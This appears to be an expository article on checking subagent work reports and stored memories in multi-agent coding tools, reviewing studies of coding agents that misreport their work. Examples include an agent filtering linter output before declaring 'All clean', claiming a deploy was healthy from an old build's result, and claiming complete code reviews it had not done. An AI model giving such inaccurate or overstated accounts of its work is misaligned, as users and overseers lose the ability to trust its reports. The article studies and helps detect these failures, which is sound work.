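# Verifying subagent reports and recalled memories in multi-agent coding systems

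## What a subagent's report and a stored memory are, and why both need checking

In a multi-agent coding system, several instances of a large language model share a programming task. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, starts other agents, called subagents, to work on the parts, and decides what to do with their results. The harness is the software that gives the models tools, runs their commands and passes messages between them. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both work this way.

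Much of what an agent in such a system knows about the code comes from text written by another agent or in an earlier session. A work report is an agent's written account of what it did, checked and found. A memory is a note that an agent stores in one session for use in a later one. Both contain claims about the code, and either can be wrong.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes in three classes. One class is verification failures, in which an agent checks nothing, checks only part of the work, or checks it wrongly. Cemri and colleagues drew the taxonomy from 150 traces, the step-by-step logs of agents at work. Their dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

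Later work has widened the list. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, and 63% of its failure episodes from GitHub fall in types that MAST lacks. That share is rough, because reading 50 episodes individually gave the same result as the type-by-type mapping in only 36. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose agents hold private state. It separates "no re-check" from "detection without consequence", where an agent finds the fault but nothing changes as a result. *MASIF* (2026) uses a model to mark "implicit failures" in 1,048 of the MAST traces and 780 others, and counts them separately from whether the run succeeded. Two people audited 45 of those traces and found 21 implicit failures that the model had missed. These papers classify failures but do not give a rate for false work reports.

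An invented example shows how a report and a memory can go wrong together. A web shop's Python code has a function, `parse_legacy_date`, that converts dates from an old order format. In early March, a subagent that a developer set up for clean-up jobs stores the memory, "`parse_legacy_date` has only one caller, `import_orders.py`." Two weeks later, a colleague writes a monthly refund script, `refund_report.py`, that also calls the function. In late April, the developer asks for a tidier date module. The orchestrator gives the job to the clean-up subagent, which reports a few minutes later, "Removed the unused function `parse_legacy_date`. All tests pass."

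### How an orchestrator hands work over

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the hand-over in Claude Code. The model in the main conversation acts as orchestrator. It matches the task against short descriptions of the available subagents, picks one, and writes a delegation message that summarises the task. The subagent then starts with a fresh context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. Into that window go the subagent's own standing instructions, the delegation message, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state that dates from the start of the parent session. The earlier conversation stays out, and so do the files that the orchestrator has already read. Whatever the brief omits, the subagent must find again or do without. (A fork, a special kind of subagent, does inherit the whole conversation.)

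The subagent sends even less back. Anthropic explains that intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and "only its final message returns to the parent". This is meant to keep bulky output away from the orchestrator. For example, Anthropic suggests using a subagent to run the test suite and report only the failing tests. If nothing fails, the orchestrator gets a sentence saying so and none of the test output.

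Codex subagents also return summaries, for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a main conversation that fills up with logs and stack traces can become less reliable. OpenAI advises telling Codex how to divide the work, whether to wait for every agent, and what summary or output to return. Specifying the output gives the orchestrator some control over the evidence it will see, since it can ask for file references, as OpenAI's sample prompt does, or for the exact test command. When many agents run at once, OpenAI says, Codex waits for all the results and then returns one consolidated response. Claude Code also lets subagents start their own subagents, down to five levels, and only the top subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. A statement about a test run may therefore have passed through several summaries before anyone acts on it.

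Coding agents can delegate work without the user asking. Claude Code does so when a task fits a subagent's description. Codex at first delegated only on explicit request, but OpenAI now also allows project or skill instructions to trigger delegation, and a setting called Ultra lets the model delegate suitable work unprompted.

Claude Code writes each subagent's full transcript to a separate file and keeps it for 30 days by default, and a Codex user can open an agent's thread with the `/agent` command. In the invented case, the transcript shows that the subagent read its memory, opened `import_orders.py`, replaced the call there with one to Python's standard library, deleted the function and ran the tests, but never searched for other callers. The orchestrator sees only the two-sentence report, so it cannot tell that "unused" is based on a seven-week-old note.

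The harness has caused some faults in reports. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished. Before version 2.1.199, a subagent whose run ended on a server error or a usage limit could return the error text as its findings. Claude Code now scans each final report before the orchestrator reads it, but it only looks for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and does not compare the report with the subagent's work.

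### How a memory reaches a later session

Claude Code begins every session with an empty context and carries knowledge over through instruction files that people write and "auto memory", notes that the model writes for itself. Each project has a memory directory on the user's machine, with an index file, `MEMORY.md`, and a separate file for each memory. At the start of a conversation, the tool loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. The model opens the other files when it needs them. When the tool writes a memory file with a standard header, it also records the time there. The model receives all this as context, which nothing enforces or confirms.

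The model is supposed to leave anything it can derive from the codebase, such as architecture and file paths, out of its main auto memory. A count of callers is such a fact, since one search recovers it. But subagents can have their own memory directories, and Anthropic's sample instruction for those is to record codepaths, patterns, library locations and architectural decisions. The note about `parse_legacy_date` fits that instruction well enough. Claude Code puts the start of the subagent's index into the subagent's own instructions, while the orchestrator's auto memory is in a separate directory. So the note affects the subagent's work but doesn't appear in the conversation where the orchestrator judges the result. If the developer gives the memory project scope and puts it under version control, colleagues' subagents will read it too.

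OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex's memory feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until an earlier thread has been idle long enough, then extracts what looks useful in the background and writes it to a local folder with supporting evidence from the thread. Later sessions receive these memories automatically. A user can choose one model to extract memories from each thread and another to consolidate them, so the model that writes a memory may not be the one that did the work. OpenAI advises users to treat memories as a recall layer and to keep rules that must always apply in checked-in documentation.

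Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after the retention period but keeps the main auto memory until the user or the model edits or deletes it. A memory can therefore outlast the transcript of the session that produced it, and then it can no longer be checked against that transcript. In the invented case, the March transcript is gone by late April under the default setting. All worktrees of a repository (parallel checkouts, often of different branches) also share one main auto memory, and a note that is accurate on one branch may never have been true on another.

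### Three faults and what to compare them with

A subagent's report and a stored memory can both be false when they are written. A memory can be false because the agent misread the code or because the summary garbled what the agent had found. A memory can also become stale, meaning that it was true at first but became false when somebody changed the code without updating the note.

To check a report, the orchestrator or the harness needs the record of the work and its result. "All tests pass" means that a certain command ran on a certain version of the code and ended in a certain way, which can be checked against the transcript. A claim in a report is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or does not support it. In the invented case, "unused" is unfaithful because the transcript contains no search that could support it, and this is clear without looking at the refund script. If the colleague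 had never written that script, the claim would have been accurate by luck but still unsupported. The result needs its own check because a subagent can describe its steps faithfully and still leave broken code.

The next agent should check a memory against today's code, because that is the code it will edit. The record of the session that produced the memory can't show whether it is still true. A stale memory, unlike a mistaken one, agrees with its own record because it was true when written. If the March transcript had survived, it might well show a careful search with a single hit, and so confirm a note that is now false.

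That comparison can show that a note is false, but not how it became false. Finding out requires searching the code as it was when the agent wrote the note. If `refund_report.py` already existed, the March session made a mistake that a check at the time would have caught. If the file was added later, a check in March would not have helped, and the note has to be checked when the code changes or when an agent next reads it. Either way, the investigator needs the note's provenance, meaning where the claim came from, when it was made, and what evidence it was based on. A timestamp like Claude Code's narrows the search, but a commit identifier would be better, because the timestamp records the last write to the note's file and several branches may have existed at that moment.

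In the invented case, the subagent relied on the stale note and so produced a false report. An orchestrator that read both would find them consistent, since the note lists one caller and, according to the report, that caller is now gone. Their agreement is not evidence that either is correct, because the report took its count from the note. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists this kind of trust as a failure mode called "filing on unchecked corroboration".

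### What a search, a diff and an exit code each settle

A search for `parse_legacy_date` across the current code returns one hit, a call in `refund_report.py`. That single counterexample refutes both "unused" and the memory's "only one caller, `import_orders.py`". An empty result would be less conclusive, because Python code can look up a function by a name it builds at runtime, a caller may be in another repository, and many search tools skip some directories by default. The subagent's edit removed the call in `import_orders.py`, so only a search of the version before the edit finds both callers.

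The subagent also has to search the right copy of the code. Claude Code can give a subagent its own worktree, which by default branches from the repository's default branch, not from the parent session's current commit. If the refund script existed only on the developer's branch, a careful subagent could search its worktree, find nothing, and send a report that was accurate for that worktree but wrong for the developer's branch.

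The diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after, confirms that the subagent removed the function's definition, as it reported. The diff also shows a change the report didn't mention: the subagent first rewrote a working call in `import_orders.py`, which made a function that was in use look unused. If the subagent had deleted an awkward test, the diff would show that too. But a diff contains only changes, so it doesn't include `refund_report.py`, which is now broken but which nobody edited. It also doesn't record which commands the subagent ran.

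The evidence for "all tests pass" is the exit code, the number a command returns when it ends, which by convention is zero for success. In the invented case, the test command returned zero after the last edit, which supports that sentence of the report. But a zero means only that none of the tests that ran failed. No test in the shop's suite loads the refund script, and Python does not look for the missing function until the script runs, so the error will not appear until the end of the month. In a language that checks such references at compile time, the build would have failed at once.

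An exit code should appear with the command that produced it. A zero from one test file doesn't show that all tests pass, and some test runners return zero when they find no tests to run. If a subagent pipes the test output through a second command to shorten it, a typical shell returns the second command's exit code by default, so a failing suite can produce a zero. If this agent or another one working in parallel edits the code after the test run, the exit code is still accurate, but only for the earlier version. The harness should supply the exit code, because "exit code 0" in the subagent's prose is another claim that needs checking.

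The checks show that the two-sentence report was only partly right. The function is gone and the tests that ran did pass, but the function was in use. The developer can repair the damage by restoring the function or changing the refund script, preferably before the edit reaches the live shop. An agent or the developer also needs to correct the memory, which the deletion has made obsolete in a new way. Otherwise, the next clean-up session will begin with a caller count for a function that no longer exists.

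## False claims in coding agents' work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for false work reports, which the failure taxonomies above do not, and describes in detail what the false claims were about. The study used real conversations between developers and coding agents. Its test for an unfaithful claim is the same one that "unused" failed in the invented case.

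In one reported case, a user's server was producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and said they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of SQL because each block started with a comment. The calls the agent had added therefore had no effect.

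### How the researchers found their cases

The conversations come from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions with command-line coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Developers of public GitHub repositories opted into a logging tool from Entire.io (*SWE-chat*, 2026). The tool records prompts, responses, tool calls and, where the agent supports it, subagent transcripts. The dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

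Yang and colleagues began their search of these sessions with labels from an earlier study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* looked for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. It covered 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from a larger collection of exported chat histories. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes and, in a second pass, removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

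The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, and in 26.66% of those from command-line sessions. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error, because the column for it did not exist.

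The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected to something, not of all reports, so it leaves out every false report that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes became rarer overall. This growth may partly reflect a change in the data, because command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common, became a larger part of it over time. The rise is not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately.

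From SWE-chat, Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these misreporting labels and traced each quotation back to the full transcript. They kept a case if a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This gave them 395 claims from 297 cases. For 56 of the claims, the surviving records did not show what state the work had been in, so the researchers classified the other 339. Two of them coded the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 would be perfect.)

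The agent's admission helped to pinpoint the disputed claim. An admission alone is weak evidence, since a model may concede a point just because the user is annoyed, so the researchers also compared each claim with the records. This comparison can't correct for how the cases were selected. A user has to notice an error before challenging it, and a feature that visibly fails is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why something works. The shares below therefore describe errors that users caught and agents acknowledged, and the mix among unnoticed errors could be different.

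### What the agents got wrong

| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes for a dropdown menu were in place, but the page's inline controls still used text boxes. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent claimed that a tool prints no completion message in a dry run, but the user had a dry run that printed it. |
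| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent said that a fix was already in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

The largest group of overstated successes is claims of completeness (110 claims), where an agent said everything was done although a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, the code did not behave as promised under some condition the promise covered. One agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings, but the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. In the remaining 56 claims, an agent said that code worked after inferring this from a real but insufficient step, as with the discarded SQL.

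Some of the misreported observations came from agents filtering their own evidence. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for formatting and other problems, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages. The line confirmed that Biome had run, but the filter had removed any output that would have shown whether the files passed.

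One of the faulty explanations concerned an app that played no sound. A subagent assigned to assess the problem suggested that an output stream might not be receiving audio from the components connected to it. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the function creating the stream produces one without audio data, though nothing the agent had observed isolated that function as the cause. The report omitted the subagent's "might", a kind of loss in summaries that the next section examines.

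### Three cases from start to finish

In Yang and colleagues' case r6748, an agent was supposed to add its work to an existing pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of code into another. The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, their own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had created a new branch in the main repository instead of updating the one in the fork, so the pull request hadn't changed.

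The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent looked up the pull request's branch and tried pushing to a branch of that name, again without effect. It then found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository, so it added the fork as a remote and pushed the merge commit there. A final check showed that the pull request now pointed to that commit and could merge cleanly. The agent could have run the same check before it wrote "Done", by comparing the pull request's newest commit with the one it had just made.

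In case r4587, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The step that promotes a build to production had returned a healthy result, but the commit identifier in that result was for an older version. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started, so users did not yet have the fix. Yang and colleagues class this as misattributed evidence, because the result was real but belonged to another version.

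In case r5260, a plugin for OpenCode, a command-line coding agent, hung at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran an initialization test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program that the plugin talks to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that it would not hang. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. The test had run without any of OpenCode's services, so it couldn't show how the plugin would behave with them.

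This last case is more borderline than the others, since "should" leaves room for doubt and the agent had asked the user to retry. The researchers acknowledge this but judge that the closing assurance went further than the test justified. They suggest giving the 19-millisecond result, mentioning the mock client, and adding that startup in OpenCode still needed checking, so that the user would know the retry was the real test.

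### Why a test can pass and the report still be false

In all three cases, an orchestrator would have got the same results by repeating the agent's checks. The 225 tests would have passed again, the old service would still have been healthy, and the mock test would have finished just as quickly. A test result holds only for one version of the code, in one place, under the conditions the test sets up. The agents also made claims their checks didn't cover, about where the work had gone in r6748, which version was running in r4587, and the conditions at startup in r5260.

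Tests written specifically for a feature can leave the same kind of gap. In another case, a task required newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same database indexes. Two tests of this requirement passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table's key already had several columns, the code stopped before the step that ensures the indexes exist. The tests did not establish what would happen to such a table if its indexes were missing.

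To check the report, an orchestrator therefore has to start from the claim and identify the record that would show it is true. For "deployed", that is the commit identifier of the running process, and for "done", it is the state of whatever the user asked for, such as the pull request. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents supply this information themselves by naming the artifact or revision a claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. They present this as a design proposal and have not tested whether it changes what readers of the reports decide.

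An agent can also describe unfinished work accurately, so the researchers want evaluators to score the report separately from the task. They propose an experiment that keeps the work fixed and varies only the report, with one overstated version, one accurate version and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task and different scores for reporting. They include the hedged version because a scorer that only punished false claims would reward agents for claiming very little. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting import. An accurate correction would remove the button from the list and keep the places where the agent had added the tooltip.

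### How often reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate from the admitted cases, so they drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions to take one complete report from each. Thirty-three sessions yielded no report, 16 reports fell outside the study's scope, and another 16 remained unresolved. Of the remaining 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

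A report in this sample typically contains several claims, so the share of claims that are false is lower than the share of reports that contain a false claim. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or they could identify an assertion in it that went beyond the records, so not every untested claim counted.

One author labelled the reports and a second author checked the labels. Someone who checks an existing label tends to agree with it more often than someone who labels from scratch, and there is no second, independent set of labels to measure agreement. Claims that the annotators could not resolve or did not extract count as correct, which lowers the figure. Because the sample takes one report per session, a report from a long session is also less likely to be selected than one from a short session.

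The larger uncertainty is whether the rate holds elsewhere. SWE-chat covers early adopters who work in public and agreed to logging. It contains no proprietary company code, and sessions that developers abandoned may have left no logs. Yang and colleagues therefore present 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They also did not measure reports from subagents to an orchestrator, which they list as future work. A user who restarts the server or opens the pull request often finds the error, whereas an orchestrator may go straight to the next step.

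*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which agents had to review code and read every file they were given. In 67.9% of runs, they did not read every file. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents instructed to delegate to subagents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, a large majority of the final responses were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

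These rates are higher than 37.24%, but the two studies measure different things. The experiment covers a single claim on a task that agents often leave incomplete, while the SWE-chat sample covers whatever claims appeared in ordinary work. The experiment's claim can be checked directly against the harness's record of opened files, without judging what a phrase like "should start normally" commits the agent to.

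*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. It did not count a report about earlier testing as unsupported just because the code failed later tests. In the tasks that involved creating a new agent, it found six unsupported reports. Four of them vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

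### What it takes to sort out a false claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases from the false report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. On average, this took 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians are lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raise the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't include the time users spent reading, testing and complaining.

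These figures include repairs to the work as well as to the report. In r6748, someone would have had to push the commit to the fork even if the agent had said from the start that this still needed doing. The false report added a period when the user believed the job was finished, and the effort of finding out why it wasn't. The study has no comparison group of accurately reported failures, so it can't separate the effects of false reports from the repairs the work needed anyway.

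Sometimes the false claim had already spread to another file. The agent that reported 14 to-do items had also written the number into the project's status file. It corrected the file after the user asked how six items had become 14, and the correction reached the user's copy through a pull request. A session that read the file before the correction would have started from the wrong number.

The researchers also labelled the tone of 849 user messages from these cases, with a model making the first pass. They found dissatisfaction in 40.28%, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first raised the problem, the share was still 30.71%. Many of these users were also dealing with software that didn't work, so the difference can't all be due to the reports.

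### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the record of the work that preceded it, but not the user's later reaction. It picks out the claims that a reader could check, compares each with the record, and returns a judgement with the relevant excerpts and its reasons. The four categories guide what it looks for.

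For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" This baseline could also read and search the record, but it had no categories or prescribed answer format. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
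| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The gap of 12.64 points in macro-F1 has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

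These percentages are consistent with a total of 484 unfaithful claims, about a fifth of all the claims in the test. By these approximate counts, FaithDetector caught 421 of them, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. The baseline caught 289, missed 195 and raised 78 false alarms. FaithDetector's main gain is therefore in catching errors that the single question missed, and it raises about one false alarm for every ten reports.

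In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch and the baseline did not. In another report, n120, an agent claimed that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally writes this file. FaithDetector was stricter than the baseline and wrongly flagged the claim, in the annotators' judgment, because nobody had confirmed that the file was there.

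Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on how much ordinary inference a checker allows. The objection has some basis, since npm can be configured not to write the file, and listing the directory would quickly settle the question. But a gate that required separate confirmation of every routine side effect would block a lot of correct work.

FaithDetector's precision would also fall if agents reported more accurately. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, about a third of its alarms would be false. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the same researchers defined the categories, labelled the reports and designed the detector around those categories. They warn that the labels may share errors with the detector. The comparison with the baseline does not show how much of the improvement comes from the categories and how much from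 the more structured procedure.

FaithDetector checks claims against the existing record. It can show that a claim lacks support there, but finding out whether the claim is true may require running another command. The researchers recommend it as an aid to reviewers, who should keep the final say on matters such as deployment. They also warn against using it naively in training, because a model may learn to evade the detector instead of reporting accurately.

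### False success in task benchmarks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted a run as a "false success" when the agent signalled completion but the benchmark's check of the final state showed a failure. In tau2-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, false successes made up 45–48% of failed runs in the airline and retail domains. In AppWorld, where coding agents operate personal apps, they made up 75.8% of failed runs in which the agent had recorded a verdict on its own work.

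These figures are shares of failures, so they aren't comparable to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, which is a share of all reports. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench are about 6% of all 9,876 runs, most of which succeeded. The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and from only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded success when they finished. The two studies also cover different errors. Advani's method would miss a wrong file count in the report on a successful task, while Yang and colleagues would not count an accurate report as an error if the task later failed.

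In tau2-bench's telecom domain, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, false successes were only 3% of failures. Advani treats the customer's independent check as a hypothesis for the low rate. The evidence is limited because only one domain has such a check, it had just 15 false successes, and other differences between the domains could also explain the result.

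He also had five models judge whether tau2-bench runs had succeeded. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (the probability of ranking a random true success above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5). The judges tended to treat confident closing language as proof of completion, and giving them the full task specification did not help. FaithDetector's results look far better, but its model is newer and it had a different task, comparing individual claims with the record. Even Yang and colleagues' simple baseline caught more than half of the unfaithful claims, so Advani's results do not show that current models cannot do such checks.

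A simple statistical classifier did better than the judges in Advani's test. Flagging the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious caught 72% of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs were not false successes. The classifier relies on typical wording and has no access to evidence that a refund or booking exists. Advani therefore recommends using it to choose which runs to inspect, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are high.

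### Ten announced fixes on AITRAP

In a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) re-checked announcements on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 autonomous agents contribute to a shared "knowledge tree". An account called `azone_god` coordinates them, fixes faults in the platform's code and announces the fixes to the other agents, with "PASS" or a similar mark. If an announced fix is missing, an agent that reads the announcement may rely on a protection that isn't there. Lei and Lei found ten claims of a specific code change in 179 announcements.

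They applied three criteria to each claim. The first required the named file's modification time to be no earlier than the announcement, and seven claims passed. The second required the protective code to be in the named file, and six passed. Searching the whole codebase raised that count to eight. The third required the announcement to contain a file path and a keyword for the protection, so that another agent could look for the fix without further help. Eight passed, but for four of those eight, the search of the named file had not found the protective code.

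Not all four failed searches point to a false claim. For fix I1, a database setting, the script searched two directories, but the setting was in a correctly named file in a third. For S4, Lei and Lei report that the code does exist in the named file, `config.py`. They cannot say which rule produced the "fail" and now list the verdict as "not reproducible". For I10 and S5, the protection was in a different file from the one announced. Without the commit history, Lei and Lei couldn't tell whether `azone_god` had edited the wrong file or edited the right one and misnamed it.

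The count of six out of ten is therefore low. It rises to seven if S4 counts as found, and to eight if the file in the third directory is also the one the announcement referred to. After these corrections, the protective code can be found somewhere for all ten claims, although the abstract raises the possibility that a fix "does not exist at all".

The timestamp criterion has a more basic flaw. It requires the file to have been modified after the agent announced the fix, but an honest agent makes the fix first and then announces it. An honest report therefore fails unless somebody happens to change the file again later, and any unrelated edit after the announcement is enough for a report to pass. Lei and Lei concede that a failure can mean the fix predated the claim, but they still count it as a failure. If the announcement included a commit identifier, a reviewer could inspect the change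 directly. An identifier would also have settled the two cases of the wrong file.

The authors, who run the platform, did the checking themselves and covered only ten claims, all from one account. They disclose that the human author operates `azone_god`, so it is unclear how much of each announcement a model wrote. They only searched for certain code and never ran it, so even the six successful searches do not show that the protections work.

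## What is lost when a subagent summarises evidence for the agent in charge

In the case of the silent app, a subagent's "might" disappeared before the final report reached the user. A summary can also omit a reason for doubt without stating anything false, and then the agent that reads it has no sign that something is missing. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured how such omissions affect an orchestrator's answers by having Claude Code and Codex answer questions from a folder of files where they had planted a forged record.

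### Four ways to read the same files

The questions concerned 180 invented facts, such as which of two people had designed the "Velra compact", so no model could have learned the answers in training. The genuine record of each fact stayed in the folder alongside the forgery, and in most versions of the test a careful reader could recognise the forgery. The researchers first confirmed that an agent answered correctly from a folder without the forgery. They counted an error if the same agent gave the forged answer when the forgery was present.

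They compared four arrangements:

- The orchestrator reads the files itself.
- The weaker model reads the files itself.
- The orchestrator delegates the reading to the weaker model and answers from its report.
- The orchestrator delegates the reading to a subagent that runs the same model as the orchestrator.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker model was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the delegated runs in Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools and left it only the tool that starts subagents. Codex has no setting for this, so they told Sol to delegate and checked each run afterwards.

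The table gives the number of errors in 180 runs. The second column lists the researchers' labels for different versions of the forgery, and a dash means they did not run that arrangement.

| Product | Version | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Delegated to weaker model | Delegated to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
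| Claude Code | correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | correction, without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | correction, without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When Opus read the files itself, it accepted the gloss and stacked forgeries once each. When it relied on Haiku, it gave the forged answer in 20 gloss runs (11%) and 75 stacked runs (42%). In Codex, Sol was never misled by the gloss version when it read the files itself, but was misled 44 times (24%) when it relied on Terra. There were almost no such errors when the subagents were as strong as the orchestrator.

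Neither delegation alone nor the wording of the brief explains the errors. Delegation over a folder without a forgery produced no errors in either product. The wording did differ, because an orchestrator asks its subagent to summarise what the files say, whereas the researchers asked a model working alone to choose between two names. But the equal-strength subagents also worked from an orchestrator's brief and made almost no errors.

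Wang and Mannby repeated the test with other models in their own small harness. In the volume version, the orchestrators made no errors in 540 runs when working alone, 11 in 540 with equally strong subagents, and 553 in 900 with weaker ones. Some of the weaker models are old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5.5 also gave the forged answer in 92 of 180 runs when it relied on GPT-5 nano.

The stacked version was also tested on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Orchestrators that did the reading themselves made no errors in 59 runs. When they delegated it, there were 8, 10 and 14 errors in 20 runs each.

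### Where delegation made little difference

Delegation can do this damage only if the orchestrator would have caught the forgery and the weaker model misses it. Without a subagent, Sol accepted the correction version in 172 of 180 runs, so a subagent could hardly make things worse. Without the warning signs, both orchestrators accepted the forgery almost every time, whether or not they used a subagent. The volume version never worked in Codex.

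Wang and Mannby acknowledge this limit, but they also state that orchestrators reading alone erred only twice in 1,080 trials. That count leaves out the versions that these orchestrators often failed to catch. Adding up every version with warning signs in their results gives 331 errors in 1,980 trials, 271 of them in Codex. Reading the files directly did not guarantee a right answer, but it led to fewer errors than delegating to a weaker model in all but one of these comparisons.

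The paper's title also overstates its results. With the stacked version, Claude Code made 75 errors and Haiku alone made 136, so the system did considerably better than its weakest agent. With the gloss version, the totals were almost equal, at 20 and 22, but only five facts appear in both sets of errors. If Opus had simply passed on Haiku's mistakes, the overlap should have been larger. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, since repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

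Wang and Mannby's statement that each product starts a cheaper subagent by default is out of date for Claude Code. In October 2025, Simon Willison quoted the product manager, Catherine Wu, as saying that Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore, the built-in subagent for searching a codebase. Since a release around the start of July, Explore has run on the main conversation's model, usually capped at Opus (Anthropic, 2026). User-defined subagents also inherit the main model unless someone chooses another.

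An Opus session with default settings is therefore closer to the equal-strength arrangement, in which Claude Code made no errors. The results for weaker subagents matter when the user chooses a cheaper model for subagents, as Anthropic suggests for controlling costs, or when the orchestrator chooses one, as Claude Code allows. By default, any subagents that a Haiku subagent starts also run on Haiku.

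### What the summaries left out

This analysis covers only Claude Code because, unlike Codex, it let the researchers read the subagent's reports to Opus. When Opus opened the stacked forgery itself, it named the warning sign in all 180 runs, but Haiku's summaries mentioned the sign in only 96 of 180.

Opus gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 runs (64%) in which the summary omitted the sign, and in 21 of the 96 (22%) in which the summary mentioned it. The omissions cannot account for all the errors, because even when the summary mentioned the sign, Opus erred much more often than when it read the file itself (once in 180 runs).

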